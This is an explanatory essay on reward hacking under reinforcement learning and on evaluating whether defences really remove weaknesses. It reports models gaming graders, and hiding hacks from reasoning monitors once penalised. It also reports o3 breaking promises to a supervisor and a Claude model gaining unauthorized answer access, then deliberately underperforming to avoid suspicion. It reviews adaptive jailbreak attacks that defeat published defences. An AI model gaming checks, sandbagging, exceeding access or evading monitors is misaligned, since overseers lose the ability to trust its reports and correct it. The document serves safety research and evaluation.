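In the earlier example of a surprising refutation, the policy gave the move a probability of 0.001, and the search first tried it after about 2,750 visits. If a long search finds that the move is strong, training raises its probability. At 0.1, by the same calculation, the search would first try the move after about 10 visits. The correction is now part of the network, so the next search can use the saved visits to find mistakes further ahead.

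But the network can only learn corrections that the search has found. If the search never tries the refutation, training reinforces the network's tendency to overlook it. The rules determine the final result z, but z is available only for positions that arise in the practice games. Large rings rarely arose in KataGo's practice games, and even after KataGo trained on attacks that used them, it lost to newly trained attackers.

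### Reinforcing whatever passes

Language-model developers use *reinforcement learning*, training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score comes from a *grader*, which can be a set of tests or a learned judge. A grader's rare mistakes matter much more during training than in a single use. Lyu and colleagues found that an untrained generator wrote an empty or superficial answer about once in 9,200 responses. If a judge always accepted such answers but passed only half of the honest attempts, then under the formula they would make up 64% of all responses after 14 rounds. Zhao, Liu and colleagues saw this happen in practice when a generator they trained against a language-model judge collapsed into writing short openers that the judge accepted as correct.

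*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. The part due to selection is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. A second term covers changes in the trait itself. In the example above, the covariance is 0.00495 and the average reward is 0.505, which gives the first rise from 1% to 2%.

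The researchers tested the equation by training a model on grade-school mathematics and tracking features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of the feature's later change, but not with the size or exact course of that change. A trait can therefore spread without earning reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does.

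An exploit also has to appear before training can reinforce it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained with many forms of reinforcement learning on exploitable verifiers learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simplified simulation in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine which one it ends up with. The risk from a flawed grader therefore depends on the model and how it behaved before training.

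Once a model has learned minor exploits, it may use more harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on minor exploits raised the rate of successful exploits on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. The model learned from direct demonstrations of exploits, not through reinforcement learning, and the training and test tasks had a similar structure.

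### Penalizing the written reasoning

Developers might try to stop exploitation by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

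These percentages measure different things, so it helps to start from 100 hacks, of which about 11 are unmentioned and 89 are mentioned. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Unmentioned hacks would be four times as common, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Someone who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse.

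In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, because training on a flawed grader can increase hacking without any penalty on the reasoning.

The result also doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. If certain words lower the score, training makes those words rarer, whether or not the model intends to hide anything. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, and one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

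Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while a second model monitored its reasoning for plans to cheat. The monitor worked well when its verdicts did not affect training. When the verdicts were part of the reward, a little training improved the model's behaviour. After too much, the model stopped stating its plans but still cheated at a significant rate.

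Models can also learn to produce misleading reasoning when no penalty is aimed at their reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on exploitable programming tasks. In some runs they added a *KL penalty*, a common part of reinforcement learning that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the original model's reasoning described real attempts, so changing only the code kept the penalty low.

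### Does training teach a model to follow its grader?

Besides particular exploits, a model may also learn the general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and doing that, which is called *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a model that does what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow their grader's preferences over their users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then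 did ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy writes 80% of its programs in the style its documents say the grader prefers, and the second writes 30% in that same style, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over users'.

The documents describe what each party wants but not how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The opposing preferences matter because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

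They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed much less from version to version.

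In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. This time, the grader and OpenAI's leadership rewarded different things in the documents, one task completion and the other honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
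|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its promise-breaking almost stopped when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents favoured task completion. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that training had removed the fault, but the behaviour still depended on what the model thought would earn reward. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

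Training a model to cheat on tests increased its reward-seeking more generally. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they modified the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

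The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets but weaker and mixed on the other two. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may be less reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret because the documents may not have been effective enough.

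The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't apply directly to the released model. A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than two of the earlier versions in a related test. The reader suggested that safety training might have removed the tendency or only masked it, either of which would lower the score.

In some examples, models consider whether they will be caught. In one that OpenAI published, a model told not to use code considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that people could see it, and followed the instructions. Højmark and colleagues cite a more serious case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also cite an Anthropic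 monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. It detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually train on many kinds of task so that a model learns general skills instead of narrow tricks, but this variety may also encourage reward-seeking. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for studying how training changes a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to break down the change in a trait into the pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more variety favours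 strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

This follows from the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a trick that works on only one kind of task appears in 1% of attempts at that task before training. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader checks, appears in only 0.01% of attempts but works on every kind of task. Each round of training doubles the odds of any strategy that works in that round, relative to honest attempts. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the narrow trick accounts for about 99% of attempts, because it started out 100 times as common as reward-seeking and both grew at the same rate. If the developers instead spend one round on each of 20 kinds of task, the odds of each narrow trick double only once, while the odds of reward-seeking double 20 times, so it ends up in about 99% of attempts.

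*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, found the same relationship in a toy model. Even when reward-seeking was very rare at the start, enough variety in training made it dominant by the end.

This remains a prediction about large models. The researchers tested the framework on several training setups, but describing how traits change doesn't show that reward-seeking will win in a particular model. Honest problem-solving also works across many kinds of task. If honest attempts pass nearly as often as reward-seeking ones, reward-seeking's advantage in the example almost disappears. The prediction is most worrying when training covers a variety of hard tasks and the graders are easy to satisfy dishonestly.

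Højmark and colleagues explain why adding more tasks may not solve the problem. Developers can counter a narrow trick by adding tasks on which it fails. But a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences will score well on the new tasks too, so the added tasks would not train it to behave differently.

### Changes to training that helped

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Several experiments have reduced bad behaviour by changing the grader or the training, and some tested the improvement with checks not used in training.

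*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest example of a better grader. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether the auditor was right about a behaviour they had planted. The auditor exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

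The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method proved harder to exploit. They also included models with no planted behaviour, so that the auditor could not do well by always raising an alarm. Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and Haiku almost never raised false alarms. Its investigations also became more realistic, although realism was not a separate part of the reward.

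These scores come from evaluations that the researchers kept out of training. The auditor also did well using different software on harder models that had learned their bad behaviour through fine-tuning. This is good evidence that its skill really improved, but the comparison judge may still have blind spots that the auditor could find in a longer training run.

Other changes to training address how exploiting a verifier affects a model's other behaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to hack real training tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Three measures countered this: preventing the hacking, varying the safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Black and colleagues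 later reproduced the hacking in open models but found much less consistent effects on other behaviour.

Inoculation prompting aims to stop the model from treating the hack as a reason to misbehave elsewhere, but it does not remove the hacking itself. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others, which found that common remedies of this kind can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until a particular context triggers it. A safety test without that trigger would then make the model look safer than it is.

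Optimizing directly for safety benchmarks can also improve models' behavior outside them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents repeatedly revised their methods to raise benchmark scores, which risked producing methods that worked only on those benchmarks, but the best methods also helped on a separate benchmark, in conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

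The benefit can depend heavily on the model. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could strengthen traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the approach with open tools in *Beneficial Trait RL*. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gains carried over to subjects outside the training data and to other alignment benchmarks, and prompts telling the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect. The same training affected the other models they tried much less. They suspect that their invented training scenarios were not good enough for those models, and that the newer models had less room to improve.

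## How can one tell whether a weakness was removed or moved?

Telling whether a weakness was removed or moved takes more than one kind of test. Random testing shows how often a system fails in ordinary use, but only an attack designed for the wrapped system shows whether someone can still deliberately make it fail. Finding faults that the system's own tests miss requires an outside check.

### What random testing can rule out

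Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from ordinary use and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)^10,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − f)^10,000 = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. When a large number n of tests produces no failures, this upper limit is about 3/n.

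The limit holds only for the mix of inputs the tester sampled. If a blind spot covers one input in 100,000, the 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it. The clean run is therefore not evidence of how the system would perform against an opponent who chooses the inputs.

Very low failure rates are also impractical to confirm by testing. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software.

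Language models make this harder to tell, because the same input can produce a good output many times and then a bad one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

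### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A small test set can contain warnings of failures that have not happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output for each test query, and finds that the highest values of p grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for the top 0.01% and 1.8 for the top 0.001%. We should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 60 tries, even though a test of 1,000 queries might not have produced a single failure.

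Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b come from the fit. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate.

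The method assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, so it does not cover an opponent who adapts. A line through ten points can also be quite inaccurate if the test set is unusual.

Estimating a small p by plain sampling is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If x₁ to xₖ are its answers, the estimate is

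p ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

P is the probability that the original model writes the answer, Q is the probability that the unsafe version does, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, whereas sampling directly from the original would take 10,000 answers on average to produce one harmful answer.

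Neutral rewording can change p enormously. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in 5,000 tries, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised the rate to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a fault is gone. The method also depends on a fallible language-model judge and on access to the model's weights.

Later work has tried to do without the unsafe version. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of their sampling to partial answers that look likely to end in failure. Some estimators return exactly zero when they find no failures, which can make a model seem safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a scoring method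 for estimators that can handle zeros and penalize underestimates more heavily.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers who defend image classifiers learned early that a failed attack can be misleading. An attacker usually calculates the classifier's *gradient*, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. The attacker then changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process.

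Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls. But the classifier still has the same blind spots, so the defence has only concealed them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on this kind of effect. They got around the rounding problem by keeping the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. For defences that changed the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

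The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy on attacked pictures fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, each tested on its own, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences, which had trained the classifier on attacked pictures, kept 47% and 15% accuracy, so the training had repaired part of the weakness.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of a concealed weakness. For example, an attacker who cannot use the gradient may do better than one who can, or random changes may fool the classifier where the gradient attack fails. Some researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

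*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them with adaptive attacks. Training on attacked pictures has held up best, but it works poorly for large models and does not protect against other kinds of alteration.

Defences for language models had much the same problem in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence that trained the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from the 2% originally reported to 96%. Separate filters did no better as a group, although the most resistant one held the rate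 to 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Attacks on an unchanged system succeed much more often when the attacker gets feedback. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could read the earlier replies. Models with similar overall rates also had different weak spots. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4 overall, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

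A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants in their open competition together succeeded on all of them. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks by pooling three attacking models as by using the best one alone.

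A tester also has to look at how the new attacks work to tell whether a weakness has become rarer or moved. If they exploit the original class of inputs, the blind spot is still there. If they exploit something else, the tester should try them on the unwrapped model, because the weakness may have existed all along. Attacks on the defended KataGo networks mostly used new versions of the old ring, but the gift attack did not depend on a ring, so a tester who looks only for known failures may miss other weaknesses.

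### What an attack costs

A wrapper that does not stop an attack may still increase the effort it takes. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records this effort in queries, elapsed time and computation. It also separates the effort needed to find an attack from the effort needed to use it.

Separating the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it matters because attackers can share what they find. Suppose one attack costs $1,000 to find and then works every time for one cent. Another costs nothing to find, but each try costs one cent and only one in 1,000 succeeds, so a success costs $10 on average. The second attack is cheaper for someone who wants a single success, but the first is cheaper beyond about 100 successes.

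*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the attack success rate against the average computation spent. The curve shows how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. If a wrapper increases the computation needed for a 50% success rate a hundredfold, it has made the weakness rarer. A curve that levels off at a low success rate is harder to interpret, because either the system has no more weaknesses to find or the attack method cannot find them.

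*Beyond the Board* reports that the defences for KataGo made new attacks harder to find. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating such added difficulty as real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can overcome it in a day. Attacks can also become easier without any change to the defended system. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences by themselves, work that until now has taken an expert.

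### Do two checkers make the same mistakes?

A second verifier catches fewer of the first one's false acceptances when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepts 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both accept one wrong answer in 10,000. But if the second also accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepts, both accept one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

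Two checkers can have the same individual error rates whether their errors are independent or shared, so a tester has to measure the overlap directly. If each checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, the first will accept about 100 of 10,000 answers known to be wrong, and the tester can run the second on those 100. The errors look independent if the second accepts about one, but if it accepts 50, the checkers share a blind spot, as the correlated panels of language-model judges did. Even a small overlap is little evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can combine separate faults, as the false Collatz proof did with two Lean kernels.

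The classic test of independence comes from ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote without discussing them. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

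Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. Six of the student programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

In 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together in two cases.

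About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the possible orders. Programs from both universities shared faults, so studying at the same university does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

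Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. They cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, which is enough to make a vote fail. They added that the UCLA study never tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

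Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on average 0.07% of the time, while a majority of three failed 0.004% of the time, about 18 times less often. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence overstate reliability.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Versions from one model, or from models with similar training, may share more faults than the students' programs did, so the same kind of test is worth repeating on them.

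### Checking accepted work from outside

The gold program was useful because the students had never seen its results on the million cases. Similarly, an auditor of a wrapped model takes a random sample of the outputs the system accepted and checks them with a verifier that played no part in producing or selecting them. METR did this when it asked maintainers to review code that had passed its tests.

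If an auditor checks 500 accepted outputs and finds 15 wrong, the best estimate is that 3% of all accepted outputs are wrong, with a plausible range of about 1.7% to 4.9%. This directly measures errors that the system's own tests miss. But the audit misses any fault that the auditor shares with the system, and it provides little evidence about attacks if the outputs came from ordinary use. Once developers start adjusting the system to satisfy the auditor, they need a new auditor.

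The auditor needs testing too. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports tests of a separately written Lean kernel on files whose correct verdicts are known. The kernel accepted 147 of 150 valid files, rejected 95 of 97 invalid ones, and declined to judge the other five. A user can treat a declined file as unchecked, which is much safer than a false acceptance. These tests cannot show how the kernel would handle an exploit nobody has discovered.

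### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a company uses a model to write functions that handle dates. The model often gets clock changes wrong, for example by assuming that a 23-hour day has 24 hours. The company adds a search that revises a draft up to 50 times and submits the first version that passes 40 tests.

1. Before testing, the evaluators write down what counts as a wrong program, what the attackers may know and how much they may spend. They also prepare an outside check that the developers never see. It compares each program with a trusted date library on thousands of random dates, using computers set to different time zones.

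2. They give the same 10,000 ordinary tasks to the model alone and to the wrapped system. Only about 300 of these involve clock changes, so even a perfect result would limit the failure rate on that class to about 1%. They therefore add 3,000 clock-change tasks, which can lower the limit to 0.1%. They count refusals separately, since a system can avoid errors by submitting nothing.

3. They repeat the run with limits of 1, 10 and 50 revisions. This shows whether the extra search mostly turns refusals into correct programs or into wrong ones that pass the tests.

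4. An engineer reads 200 programs that passed both the tests and the outside check, looking for faults that both missed.

5. Two teams attack the system with full knowledge of the search and the tests. One starts from the known clock-change failures, and the other looks for any wrong program it can get accepted. Both record their costs and try the same attacks on the model alone.

6. For 1,000 ordinary tasks, the evaluators run the system repeatedly to estimate how often each one ends in a wrong submission. They use the highest values to forecast the worst case among the 100,000 tasks expected each month, then compare the forecast with the first month of real use.

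Suppose the main results are these:

| Measurement | Model alone | Wrapped system |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-change errors per 10,000 ordinary tasks | 300 | 10 |
| Time-zone errors per 10,000 ordinary tasks | 5 | 60 |
| Attacker's requests per clock-change error | 1 | 400 |
| Attacker's requests per time-zone error | 200 | 3 |

Total errors fell from 305 to 70, so the wrapper helps ordinary users. The clock-change blind spot remains, though it is 30 times rarer and an attacker needs 400 times as many requests to exploit it. The easiest attack now involves time zones. The company's test computer uses Coordinated Universal Time, which has no clock changes. The search often returns a program that reads the computer's time zone, which can pass all 40 tests there and still give wrong results elsewhere.

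The company's own tests report no errors in any submitted program, so they hide both problems. Running the tests under many time-zone settings should fix the newer problem. The evaluators would then need fresh cases for the outside check and a new round of attacks, because the developers have seen the old ones.
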